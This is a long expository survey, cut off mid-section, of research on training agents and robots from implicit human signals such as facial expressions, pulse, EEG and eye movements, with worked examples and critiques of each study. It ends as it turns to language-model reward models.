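In 2007, Joost Broekens added facial expressions to a robot's ordinary reward, with nine stickers on the trainer's face to help the software. *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) used expressions to replace some of the button presses that told an agent it had made a mistake. In its simulated task, inspired by prosthetic arms, the agent had to choose a grip for each object and then move forward to grasp it. Only the user knew which grips were acceptable. Pressing the button gave the agent a reward of −5 and sent it back to the start. One version of the agent received the identities of the object and the current grip. The other received only the positions of 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, and it learned which expressions tended to come before a button press.

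When every object was new, the user pressed the button about 137 times over 15 objects with the face-reading agent and 624 times with the agent that couldn't see the user's face. The face-reading agent had learned to keep changing grips until the user gave it a "go ahead" expression. It never learned which grip suited which object, so it would be unable to choose the right one without the camera. The comparison also favoured it, because the other agent could not apply what it learned about one object to the next. When there were only two grips to choose from, the other agent did better. All the data came from one well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible, so these expressions were explicit feedback.

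Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined a person's feedback with the ordinary reward for finishing a task. Their agent makes two predictions about each action a in situation s: the future task reward, Q(s, a), and the person's feedback, H(s, a). It chooses the action that maximises

α_q·Q(s, a) + α_h·H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, but α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so after 10,000 steps it has fallen to 0.37. The person guides the agent's early exploration and the task reward gradually takes over, which helps if the person gets bored and leaves.

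To demonstrate the method with real faces, the researchers had a small robot car learn its way through a maze. A happy face counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness counted as −1. The software got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned. Random errors at this rate reduce the average feedback on a good move from 1 to 0.70 (0.85 − 0.15), which is still positive. Smiles of frustration would do more harm, because the fixed rule counts every one as praise.

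The detailed comparisons in *DQN-TAMER* used a program instead of real people to give feedback. The program approved whenever the agent moved closer to its goal. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) objects that real feedback tends to be positive, depends on the agent's current behaviour and changes over time. The simulations still show that a short delay can matter when feedback is simply added to the task reward. Immediate feedback helped, but when feedback arrived up to two steps late, the agent did no better than one with no feedback.

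### Telling trainers that their faces count

People who know that a camera is reading their faces can make their expressions clearer. Li and colleagues tested this at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 each trained a Mario agent for up to 15 minutes. The researchers told some visitors that happy and sad expressions would count as reward and punishment alongside their key presses. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that compared their agent with those of relatives or friends training in the same room. Only the key presses actually trained the agents, because reading faces live in a busy museum was too difficult.

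The researchers then trained a neural network to tell positive from negative key presses using two seconds of video around each press. The table shows its accuracy on people who were not in its training data. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that faces count | 66% | 73% |
| Told that faces count | 70% | 78% |

Telling people that their facial expressions mattered raised accuracy by four or five points, and competition raised it by seven or eight. The instruction mainly made people move their mouths more, while competition increased movement across almost the whole face. Motivating people may therefore help more than asking them to be expressive, although some of the extra expressions could have been reactions to a brother's score.

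To test whether an agent could learn from these faces, the researchers replayed the recorded training sessions and replaced each key press with the network's prediction. In three of the four groups, the agents did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that always received feedback with the correct sign.

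The replay made learning easier because the network received images of a face only when a key press had already marked the moment as feedback. A system using only a camera would have to find those moments among thousands of frames. This is a serious gap, since faces were originally meant to replace feedback after people stop pressing keys. The replay also made learning harder, because the recording fixed Mario's moves and trainers never saw or reacted to what the agent had learned from their faces.

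Posed expressions are also tiring to keep up. If people have to exaggerate every reaction, giving feedback through a camera saves them little effort over pressing a button.

### Learning from people who were not asked to teach

Cui and colleagues tried to learn from observers who had no reason to perform for the agent. Their framework, EMPATHIC, assumes that the person has a reward function R_H, a view of how good or bad each outcome is, which the agent never sees. The agent sees only reactions x, which follow a probability distribution

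Ξ(x | trajectory, R_H)

where the trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions so far. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible under R_H, so it has to work backwards from the reactions to the reward function most likely to have produced them.

The researchers tied each observer's pay to the agent's score so that they would know what the observers wanted and could learn what their reactions meant. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The observers started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to hire the taxi for each of three sessions, and gained or lost chips after each one. They could also choose how their vehicle looked, which was meant to make them care more about it. The researchers said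 they were recording reactions for research and did not mention teaching the agent. The taxi chose its targets at random, so it sometimes headed for passengers and sometimes for parked cars.

Because of the payments, the researchers knew what each observer wanted, but the payments probably also made the observers react more strongly than most people do to a robot vacuum cleaner.

Software measured the action units and head position in each frame of video. It subtracted a running average from the head position and analysed the remaining movement by frequency to pick out the regular back-and-forth motion of nods and shakes. It then merged neighbouring frames, keeping the highest value of each feature. The decoder took a window of 13 merged frames starting at the event and estimated the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. The decoder received no information about the taxi's position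 or actions, so in principle it could work for a different task.

The window replaces TAMER's formula for delay. Observers could see events coming, and their expressions were most likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. The researchers tried many windows within that range, and the one that worked best excluded the time before the event.

In simplified notation, training minimised

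L = −log P(correct reward) − λ₁·log P(correct sign) + λ₂·‖a − o‖

The first term penalises the decoder for giving a low probability to the reward that occurred. The second penalises it for giving a low probability to the correct sign, and the best setting gave this term double weight (λ₁ = 2). In the third term, *a* records gestures such as frowns and nods, which two of the researchers had marked by hand, and *o* is the network's prediction of them. Predicting gestures helps the network find useful features in a small dataset.

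Suppose the taxi hits a parked car and the decoder gives −5 a probability of 0.5. The first term of the loss is 0.69, however the decoder divides the other half. If it gives 0.2 to +6 (a pickup) and 0.3 to −1 (a milder crash), the second term is 0.45. If it swaps those two probabilities, the second term rises to 0.71. The loss is therefore higher when the decoder mistakes the crash for a pickup than when it mistakes it for a milder crash.

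### From reactions to a reward function

Once trained, the decoder can help an agent that doesn't know which objects are good. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, and the agent begins by giving each assignment m a probability of 1/6. After every event it updates them:

P(m | reaction) ∝ P(m) × P(the reward that m assigns to this event | reaction)

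In an invented example, the taxi picks up a passenger, and the decoder uses the observer's facial reaction to give probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 to rewards of +6, −1 and −5. The taxi then hits a parked car, and the decoder gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For each assignment of rewards to events, the two matching probabilities are multiplied. These products add up to 0.73, and dividing each by that total gives the assignment's new probability.

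| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.300 | 0.41 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.180 | 0.25 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 | 0.17 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.050 | 0.07 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 | 0.06 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.030 | 0.04 |

Two ambiguous reactions have raised the probability of the true assignment, in the top row, from 0.17 to 0.41. The two assignments that favour passengers now have a combined probability of 0.66, which is enough for the taxi to start pursuing passengers. Another pair of the same reactions would raise the true assignment's probability to 0.63. The agent follows a nearly optimal plan for the most probable assignment and keeps updating the probabilities as it drives.

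The rule assumes that each reaction is separate evidence, and it can fail badly when that is false. If an observer smiles at everything and the decoder treats every smile as a probable +6, the most probable assignment will give +6 to whatever the taxi hits most often, and the taxi will then hit it even more often. The rule also works properly only if the three rewards were about equally common in the training recordings, because otherwise the decoder favors the most common one. The taxi's random choice of targets helped keep them balanced.

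### How well EMPATHIC worked

Before relying on a decoder, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched the observers' faces next to a version of the game with coloured masks hiding what the objects were, and ranked the three objects from best to worst. Their scores were rank correlations (Kendall's τ), where 1 means every pair is in the right order, −1 means every pair is reversed and guessing averages 0. The average score was 0.21, equivalent to about 60% of pairs in the right order. Only one of the six did reliably better than chance, scoring 0.57, and another scored below zero.

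The decoder beat chance on recordings it had not trained on (p = 0.0024, so guessing would do this well about once in 400 tests). Without the hand-marked gestures, the result was weaker but still significant (p = 0.02). However, the decoder had trained on other recordings of the same 17 people.

Live sessions with ten new people were a harder test. In nine sessions, the taxi scored better than one driving at random. In seven, the most probable assignment at the end led the taxi to chase passengers. Choosing the final assignment at random would produce this result in seven or more sessions only about 2% of the time. The trials were informal because the researchers had to recruit unpaid friends and test them at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers suspect this hurt the results, though friends may also have been keener than strangers to see the taxi succeed.

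The decoder also showed some ability to transfer to another task. Fourteen of the original observers watched a robot arm sort objects into a recycling bin, with a reward of 2 for each can and −1 for anything else. The researchers used the decoder, which had trained only on reactions to the taxi, to score how positive the viewers' faces were during eight sequences of movements. When the scores were averaged across viewers, their ranking of the sequences had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking (p = 0.034). However, there were only eight sequences, and the decoder had already trained on these viewers' reactions.

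Smiles made up a large share of the observers' gestures but did not track pickups or crashes. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, with the peak about 1.5 seconds after the event. A fixed rule that counts happy faces as +1, like the one in *DQN-TAMER*, would therefore have worked poorly here. The −1 and −5 events also produced very similar gestures. This matters little if the taxi can avoid both, but the gestures would be little help if it had to choose between a roadblock and a parked car.

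The researchers also tried to predict from faces how good each move was, including its advantage over the taxi's usual behaviour. None of these predictions beat always guessing the average. Two consecutive moves can differ greatly in value while the observer's face barely changes, so almost identical inputs had different labels. The successful version only had to learn which events people liked. A conventional planning program, which already knew the map, worked out how to reach them.

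### Drawings that make people smile

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, applied facial feedback to Sketch RNN, a neural network that turns a list of 128 numbers into a simple sketch of, say, a cat or a crab. In a pilot with seven people, expressions of contentment (r = 0.58) and amusement (0.55) went with high ratings of the sketches, while concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41) went with low ratings. People who looked as if they were concentrating were probably trying to work out what the drawing was.

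Next, 28 people looked at 334 sketches while their webcams recorded their expressions, and the researchers measured each expression against that viewer's own average. One network learned to predict the expressions from a sketch's 128 numbers. A second network learned to adjust those numbers so that the first predicted more amusement and contentment and less concentration and sadness. Each type of object had fewer than 70 examples, which was enough only because Sketch RNN had already learned to draw by training on a huge collection of human sketches.

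The researchers then compared the original and retrained versions without telling viewers which was which. The retrained version's sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness. Contentment and concentration also changed in the intended directions, but not significantly. When 79 people chose between pairs of sketches, they preferred the retrained version 2,843 times and the original 1,770 times, or 62% to 38%. The significance test overstates the certainty of this result because it treated every choice as independent, although each person made dozens. Still, this is some of the better evidence for facial feedback, because the researchers trained on expressions and then tested on deliberate choices.

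The training worked even though many smiles had nothing to do with the quality of the drawing. People smiled at the idea of an AI making sketches and at their own faces on the screen, and one viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. Such smiles can occur with good and bad sketches alike, so they add noise without favouring either. People also looked sadder and less concentrated as they saw more sketches during a session. A system that kept learning throughout the session could wrongly treat this change as a decline in the quality of its sketches.

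The retrained network drew cats with larger, smiling faces. People may have liked these cats better, or they may have just smiled back. Their choices show that they preferred the new sketches overall, but not whether the sketches were better drawn or showed friendlier subjects. A user who wanted a fierce cat would be worse off with the retrained network. Jaques and colleagues also suggest that an AI motivated by people's visible satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests, but an experiment with sketches can't establish this.

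### Noticing a robot's mistakes

Several robotics projects from 2025 and 2026 use people's reactions only to detect that something has gone wrong. A robot that detects a mistake can stop and ask, so a false alarm delays it by only a few seconds.

*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot arm that uses people's reactions to detect its own errors while helping them assemble a bench or pack boxes. The software monitors the user's facial action units for changes that may signal an error, and raises an alarm if these changes fill more than half of a four-second window. If the robot has moved within the past three seconds, it pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If it hasn't, the software ignores the alarm. When the user answers yes, the software temporarily becomes less sensitive. It also listens for exclamations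 and direct reports of errors.

Fourteen people used this robot, and another 14 used a robot that waited for users to report errors. The first robot detected assembly errors after 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 for the second, and packing errors after 4.8 seconds, compared with 6.7. Faces triggered about 23% of the detections in assembly and 46% in packing, so they explain only part of this improvement. People also reported errors sooner to the robot that asked questions, and in packing their reports came slightly earlier on average than the detections from faces and exclamations. The questions may have encouraged people to speak up. One participant had not planned to mention a mistake until the robot asked.

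Better sensors could make these reactions easier to recognise. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) put two small infrared cameras on a neckband, pointing up at the wearer's chin and cheeks, so that they still record the face when the wearer turns away from the robot. They showed people videos of humans and robots failing, such as a robot falling over during a football match, and videos in which nothing went wrong. On people who were not in the training data, their decoder recognised reactions to failure with 65.8% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for standard face-tracking software with an ordinary camera. Both results are modest, since always answering "no failure" would have scored about 58%.

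Accuracy with the neckband rose to 84.7% when the decoder trained on 5% of a person's own data. But the researchers chose that 5% at random from recordings made at 12 frames a second, so many test frames came from almost the same moment as a training frame. This probably makes accuracy look much higher than it would be on a later day, as with the skin conductance decoders that trained and tested on overlapping recordings.

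People may show almost no reaction when a robot makes a mistake in conversation. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 40 people talking about recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After each exchange, people pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. The best decoder scored 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same method scored 0.78 on short internet clips of obvious confusion, so it could recognise clearly confused faces.

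Human judges also had trouble spotting mistakes from people's reactions. Seventeen people watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and classified 56% correctly, and they agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. Six of the 20 contained mistakes, so answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%. The participants in the exchanges had evidently noticed errors without visibly reacting. The button may have contributed, since people who can report a mistake by pressing it have less reason to frown. The participants also had nothing at stake, unlike the taxi's paid observers.

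Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. The 49 people who used it, alone or in groups, had something at stake because it was making their coffee. People reacted to 42 of its 43 errors. The coders had an easier task than a robot would, because they knew when each error had happened and could look for a reaction afterwards. A robot would have to distinguish those reactions from everything else people do.

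| Behaviour | Share of errors that drew it | Share of interactions with it at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

The columns are not directly comparable because an interaction lasted about five minutes, which gave people longer to smile. That extra time also makes the zeros more striking. Grimacing was a reliable sign of trouble, but a robot relying on grimaces alone would have missed almost four in five errors. Reaching in to help was equally specific and twice as common, and a robot could detect it without reading faces.

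Timing was a bigger problem than in the laboratory. The first reaction came 18.8 seconds after an error on average, with a standard deviation of 37 seconds, partly because people were looking at their phones or talking to friends. If a robot made ten decisions a second, the average delay would span 188 decisions. TAMER's method could spread the credit over all of them, but each would get very little.

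After reacting to an error, people also reacted to its consequences. When the robot dropped a coffee capsule, for instance, it carried on and brewed plain water. A rule that attributes each reaction to the most recent action would penalise the brewing rather than the dropped capsule. Some returning customers reacted when the robot succeeded at a step it had previously got wrong, and one said, "oh it worked this time". These reactions depended on what people had come to expect, as did the slider feedback on virtual dogs.

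Sensors have improved, and a robot can now use people's facial expressions to detect errors while it works. Reading a new person's face is still difficult, and none of these four projects trained the robot's behaviour on the reactions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* trained a simulated robot arm in 2025, but on EEG signals.

The assembly robot's questions could help with both problems. Each answer labels the expression that prompted the question, so a robot could collect examples of how its own user looks when something is wrong and record which actions led to a confirmed mistake. So far the robot uses the answers only to adjust how easily it raises an alarm, but its designers also propose using them to retrain the decoder.

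## Training agents on the bodily responses of people doing the task

An agent can also learn from the bodily responses of someone doing the task, such as a driver whose pulse changes as the road narrows. Researchers record people's pulse while they drive, then train a neural network to predict it from what the driver sees. The agent can then train without anyone present. At each step, the network uses the agent's view of the road to estimate how a human driver's pulse would have responded, and that estimate becomes part of the reward.

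This design allows an agent far more practice than EMPATHIC, the system that learned from people watching a simulated taxi, because EMPATHIC needs a person's facial reaction to every event it evaluates. But nobody is there to react when the agent does something new. Early in training, an agent often ends up in positions that experienced drivers avoid, and the network's estimates of how a driver would have felt there are only guesses.

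### Predicting a driver's pulse

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) asked four people to drive a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps and find the exit. All four had at least seven years of driving experience. Each drove for about 20 minutes with an optical sensor on one index finger. The sensor measured pulse amplitude, which falls under stress as the finger's arteries tighten.

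In one recording, the driver's pulse amplitude began to fall before the car hit a wall. This early warning is the main attraction of the method. A penalty for crashing arrives only after the crash and doesn't show which earlier decision caused it. A reward based on the pulse can discourage a risky approach to a wall even when the car doesn't crash.

The researchers rescaled each driver's amplitudes so that 0 was the lowest in the recording and 1 the highest. They then trained a network to predict the amplitude from the camera image, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. They used the first three-quarters of each drive for training and the rest for testing. This split gives a fairer test than one that puts neighbouring moments in both the training and test data, though it still tests the network on the same driver in the same maze.

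The typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the driver, and random guesses had errors about 0.2 higher. The main driving experiments all used the network trained on one man, P1. It was the least accurate of the four networks, with an error of 0.189, although McDuff and Kapoor report that the others gave similar results.

Random guessing is an easy standard to beat. For P1, it had an error of 0.339. If the guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, they had a variance of 1/12, which a constant guess does not have. Always predicting 0.5 would then have had an error of

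√(0.339² − 1/12) = 0.178

which is slightly better than P1's network. The same calculation for P2 gives 0.231, compared with 0.100 for that driver's network, so the view did help to predict the pulse for at least one person. McDuff and Kapoor don't explain how they drew the random guesses. If they drew them from the recorded amplitudes, P1's network did better than a constant too.

### Balancing speed and calm

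The agent's total reward combines the task reward r with the predicted amplitude r̃:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

The weight λ runs from 0, where only the predicted pulse counts, to 1, where only the task counts. In an invented example, an agent rewarded for speed can take a clear path, take a faster path beside a wall, or stand still in the open.

| Choice | Speed | Predicted amplitude | Reward at λ = 0.1 | Reward at λ = 0.25 | Reward at λ = 1 |
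|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| Path beside the wall | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.475 | 1.0 |
| Standing still | 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 |

If only speed counted, the wall would score highest. At λ = 0.25, the clear path scores highest by far, with 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.875. At λ = 0.1, the agent scores highest by not moving.

McDuff and Kapoor tested the combined reward on three tasks: keeping up speed, getting far from the starting point, and reaching a goal worth 10 points. A collision ended the attempt and cost 10 points. On all three tasks, agents with a suitable mix of the two rewards learned faster than agents with only one of them. The best value of λ varied by task, but values around 0.25 worked well. Agents with a low λ soon learned to avoid crashes but barely moved, like the agent in the example that stands still.

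The researchers also tried reducing the influence of the pulse over time, with

λ = 1 − 1/N

where N is the number of the current attempt. The pulse supplies the whole reward in the first attempt, 10% in the tenth and 2% in the fiftieth. On the speed task, this agent drove for longer before crashing than one with λ fixed at 0.25, probably because it learned to avoid walls before it had much reason to go fast.

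A fading weight also limits the damage from a poor pulse predictor, since the task reward eventually dominates. But it suits only cases where the pulse signal is used to help the agent learn the task. If the aim is a ride that keeps passengers calm, the agent still needs some measure of their comfort at the end of training.

### What the pulse may have added

The network might simply have learned to estimate the distance to the nearest wall, which a car can measure without anyone's pulse. McDuff and Kapoor therefore trained another agent on the speed task with the predicted amplitude replaced by

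1 − e^(−d)

where d is the distance to the wall. The agent with the pulse network earned more task reward and drove for longer before crashing. The researchers suggest that the network had learned about other dangers, such as turning at high speed. This is hard to reconcile with their description of its input, which appears to be one still image at a time, because a still image does not show how fast the car is moving.

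The wall formula may also have been a weak baseline. If d is in metres, the reward is 0.63 at one metre and already 0.95 at three, so it gives the agent little reason to prefer a wide road to a fairly narrow one. A formula based on the time left before a collision would have been a harder test.

Another possible explanation is that the predicted amplitude is normally positive, so the agent earns some reward for every extra second on the road and none after a crash. A constant reward of 0.5 would also encourage the agent to stay on the road, even though it contains no information about drivers. The wall formula is always positive too, so the pulse network's advantage over it suggests that the pulse added something more. Training an agent with a constant reward, or with a network fitted to shuffled pulse recordings, would show how much the pulse added.

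Timing is another weakness. The researchers matched images to the pulse by the computer's clock, and the simulator recorded 20 images a second. If a driver's arteries take two seconds to tighten, the lowest pulse amplitude coincides with an image 40 frames after the one that caused it. The network may then learn that the open road after a tight corner is dangerous. Drivers often anticipate the corner, which partly offsets the delay.

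The most basic objection is that a low pulse amplitude can accompany excitement as well as danger. In a maze, most excitement probably comes from nearly hitting something. On an empty mountain road, a driver's pulse amplitude may fall because the drive is thrilling, and an agent trained to avoid that response would avoid what the driver enjoyed most. Two of the four participants found the maze very stressful and two found it only a little stressful, so even in this setting the signal may not have meant the same thing for everyone. The experiment also took place in a simulator, so nobody had reason to fear an injury.

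### Smiles as a reason to explore

Smiles might indicate whether a feeling is positive or negative, which the pulse does not. Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, filmed five drivers' faces for an average of 11 minutes each as they explored a simulated maze. Software estimated the probability that the driver was smiling in each video frame, and a network learned to predict this probability from the view ahead.

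The researchers did not use the predicted smiles to train a driver from scratch, because reinforcement learning would have needed a very large number of attempts to produce a useful one. They first trained a network f to imitate a human driver's steering. At each moment, the car then chose the steering angle a that maximised

f(x, a) + γ·h(x, a)

where x is the current view, h is the smile predicted for looking in that direction, and γ is a weight, set to 6. Suppose that f gives going straight 0.5 and turning left 0.3, while the predicted smiles are 0.10 and 0.15. Going straight scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and turning left scores 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. The car turns left, so at this weight a small difference in predicted smiles can overrule the imitated driver.

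The table compares three versions of the car over 2,000 seconds of driving at a constant speed, with a restart at a random place after each crash.

| Steering based on | Average drive before a crash | Area covered per drive | Area covered per second | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.9 seconds | 727 m² | 13.8 m² | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted pulse | 87.6 seconds | 953 m² | 10.9 m² | 23 |
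| Imitation and predicted smiles | 79.8 seconds | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² | 27 |

Zadok and colleagues conclude that positive feelings encourage exploration. The car with predicted smiles covered 46% more ground per drive than the one that only imitated, but slightly less ground per second, so the gain came from crashing less often rather than from seeking out new places faster. If crashes are independent, the drop from 38 crashes to 27 could easily be chance, because the difference of 11 has a standard error of about √(38 + 27), or 8.

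A reward for smiling and a reward for staying calm both led to longer drives. Both networks may have partly learned to recognise open road, where drivers are relaxed and have time to smile. Comparing the smile network with a simple measure of open space would have tested this.

The images the car collected also helped train other vision software. A network learning to label the parts of a scene needed about half as many drives from the smile-guided car as from the imitating car to reach a given error. The smile-guided drives were about 50% longer, so the saving in driving time was closer to a quarter.

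### Columbia's brain, eye and heart signals

Columbia University's licensing office, Columbia Technology Ventures, advertises a system that trains AI using brain activity (EEG), pupil size and heart rate, and reports that it has been validated in a simulated car. The experiment that best matches this is in *Towards personalized human AI interaction* (Shih, Jangraw and colleagues, 2017). It used EEG, pupil size and how long people looked at each object, but not heart rate, which the researchers mention only as a possible addition.

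They wanted the car to slow down near things that interested its passenger. The data came from an earlier experiment, described in *Neurally and Ocularly Informed Graph-based Models for Searching 3D Environments* (Jangraw, Wang and colleagues, 2014). People travelled through a virtual city and had to count objects in an assigned category, such as grand pianos, so "interest" here meant that an object was relevant to the task. A classifier used their brain and eye signals to predict which objects were targets, and image-recognition software extended those predictions to similar objects that the person had not seen.

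The agent earned 1 point for staying 5 to 60 metres behind the car in front and lost 10 for leaving that range. It also gained 3 points when an object classified as a target was in view and lost 1 for any other object. Training took too many hours to keep a passenger connected, so the researchers simulated each person's classifier. The simulation made random errors as often as the real classifier had in their tests.

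The results show that this method depends heavily on avoiding false alarms. For one participant, the classifier recognised 83% of targets and mistook about 1% of other objects for targets. The average reward was therefore 2.34 near a target and −0.95 near anything else, which encouraged the agent to stay near targets. For another participant, the classifier recognised 98% of targets but also misclassified 95% of other objects. The average rewards were 2.93 and 2.80, so the agent had almost no incentive to favour targets. The agent learned the preferences of eight of the ten participants, and overall it kept targets in view about 20% longer than other objects.

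Shih and colleagues did not retrain the car with individual signals removed, so we can't tell how much the eye signals contributed to its driving. The best evidence comes from a later experiment on classification alone. *Integrating neural and ocular attention reorienting signals in virtual reality* (Lapborisuth, Koorathota and colleagues, 2021) compared classifiers that used EEG, pupil size or looking time with one that combined all three. In data from 18 people, the combined classifier was significantly better than any of the others. It ranked a random target above a random non-target 79% of the time when people kept their heads still and 77% when they could turn them.

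Eye tracking therefore added information that EEG lacked, and looking time alone could identify targets for most people. Pupil size was most informative about 1.7 seconds after an object appeared, compared with about half a second for EEG, so pupil size would be less useful for fast decisions. An eye tracker might be enough for a car that slows down near interesting sights. But people also look for a long time at things that worry or confuse them, and the experiments did not test whether participants enjoyed the ride.

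### Cars that adapt to their passengers

Few driving systems published in 2025 or 2026 train an agent on passengers' pulse, pupils or sweat. Most still define comfort by the car's movement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that many systems left comfort out of the reward and that there was no standard way to include it. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a comfort mode that rewards a safe gap to the car in front and subtracts the square of the jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). The same jerk brings the same penalty whether a passenger is nervous or enjoys a lively drive.

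Bodily signals could help personalise such a formula, since they respond to how a car drives. In *Keep Calm and Ride Along*, Dillen, Ilievski and colleagues measured 20 passengers in a real autonomous vehicle. Skin conductance helped predict how comfortable the passengers felt, and a nearby car in front raised all the bodily responses measured. *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals* describes a test of 32 people on a closed track, in which the size and number of skin conductance responses also varied with driving style.

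Facial expressions look less promising for this purpose. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, recorded 32 people in a driving simulator. Participants reported discomfort when the car cornered and braked, especially with a more dynamic driving style, but facial emotion recognition software did not detect that they felt unsafe.

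The European project SUaaVE, described in *Development of Empathic Autonomous Vehicles Through Understanding* (2022), set out to adapt automated cars to passengers' states during the journey, and tested its model of emotion in a simulator with a comfort mode and a sport mode. Choosing between a few modes is safer than retraining the car, because engineers can test each mode in advance and a misread signal can only select the wrong one. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses passengers' comparisons of rides to estimate how each of them weighs speed against smoothness and motion sickness. It mentions emotion recognition only as a possible source of feedback.

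The closest recent successor to *Visceral Machines* uses EEG instead of pulse. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded the EEG of 20 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator as the car ahead braked without warning. They trained a network to predict from the scene whether a driver's brain would respond strongly, and its predictions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The driving agent then lost reward in scenes where the network predicted a strong response.

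In the emergency braking test, this agent scored 79 out of 100, compared with 16 for standard reinforcement learning. A third agent, which scored 66, learned from people's judgments of video clips. Three people made 2,000 comparisons between clips in about ten hours. Scores varied so much between training runs that the brain-based agent's lead over the third agent could be due to chance. Explicit feedback, which needs no electrodes, may therefore have worked about as well here.

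*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) applies a similar design outside driving, without brain recording. It uses heart rate, skin temperature and room conditions to predict how comfortable each person is, then trains a controller to choose temperatures that raise the predicted comfort. It also penalises unnecessary changes, which should stop the controller from reacting to every small fluctuation in the signals. The controller learned from an existing dataset, so the people in that dataset never experienced the temperatures it chose. Like a car trained this way, it would next need to be tested with new people who can report whether they prefer it.

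## Experiments with language models

People usually rate a conversation as a whole, which doesn't show which of a chatbot's replies helped and which annoyed the user. Training works better with a score for each reply. Because listeners react throughout a conversation, their facial expressions might show which replies contributed to the rating.

Since 2024, researchers have used listeners' faces and readers' eye movements to build reward models for language models. Data on faces has helped when combined with people's ratings, but training on faces alone has often made a model worse. Eye movement data has improved predictions of which answer people prefer, but it has not yet clearly led to better language models.

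### Dividing one rating among many turns

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called GELI, which combines a final rating with the listener's facial expressions. The data came from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations averaging 31 minutes. After each conversation, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. Their facial expressions were reactions to another person, not to an AI.

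GELI trains a reward model that receives only text. It reads the conversation so far and one speaker's next utterance, and gives that utterance a score r. Training pushes the scores towards two targets. Together they should add up to the listener's final rating R. Individually, each should be close to f, which is 1 if software judged the listener's face positive in response and 0 otherwise. For one conversation, training minimises

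L = λ·(R − Σ rₜ)² + (1 − λ)·mean of (fₜ − rₜ)²

where λ sets the balance between the rating and the face.

Suppose a speaker makes four utterances, the listener looks pleased only after the third, and the final rating is 6. Scores of 6, 0, 0 and 0 match the rating, but so do four scores of 1.5, so the rating alone doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the utterances. With λ = 0.2, the scores that minimise L are 1, 1, 2 and 1. The rating raises all four scores, and the pleased expression adds an extra point to the third. The scores add up to 5 instead of 6 because the facial targets reduce the total. A real network has to find wording that goes with high ratings and pleased faces across many conversations, rather than choose each score freely.

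Lee and colleagues then used the reward model to fine-tune Llama 2, an open language model. Llama 2 wrote replies at points taken from the conversations, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted Llama 2 to increase

score − γ·(divergence from the original model)

The penalty, weighted by γ, discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

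This stage needs no camera because the reward model works from words alone, so it can learn only those reactions that the words make predictable. Lee and colleagues tested how predictable they are by asking people to read a conversation and its next utterance, without the video, and judge whether the utterance would leave the listener feeling positive. The average judgement was only 0.087 higher, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, for utterances after which the listener had looked positive. The difference was statistically significant, but its small size suggests that listeners' recorded expressions depended mostly on something other than the words, such as tone of voice, the listener's character or mistakes by the software.

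### What readers thought of the replies

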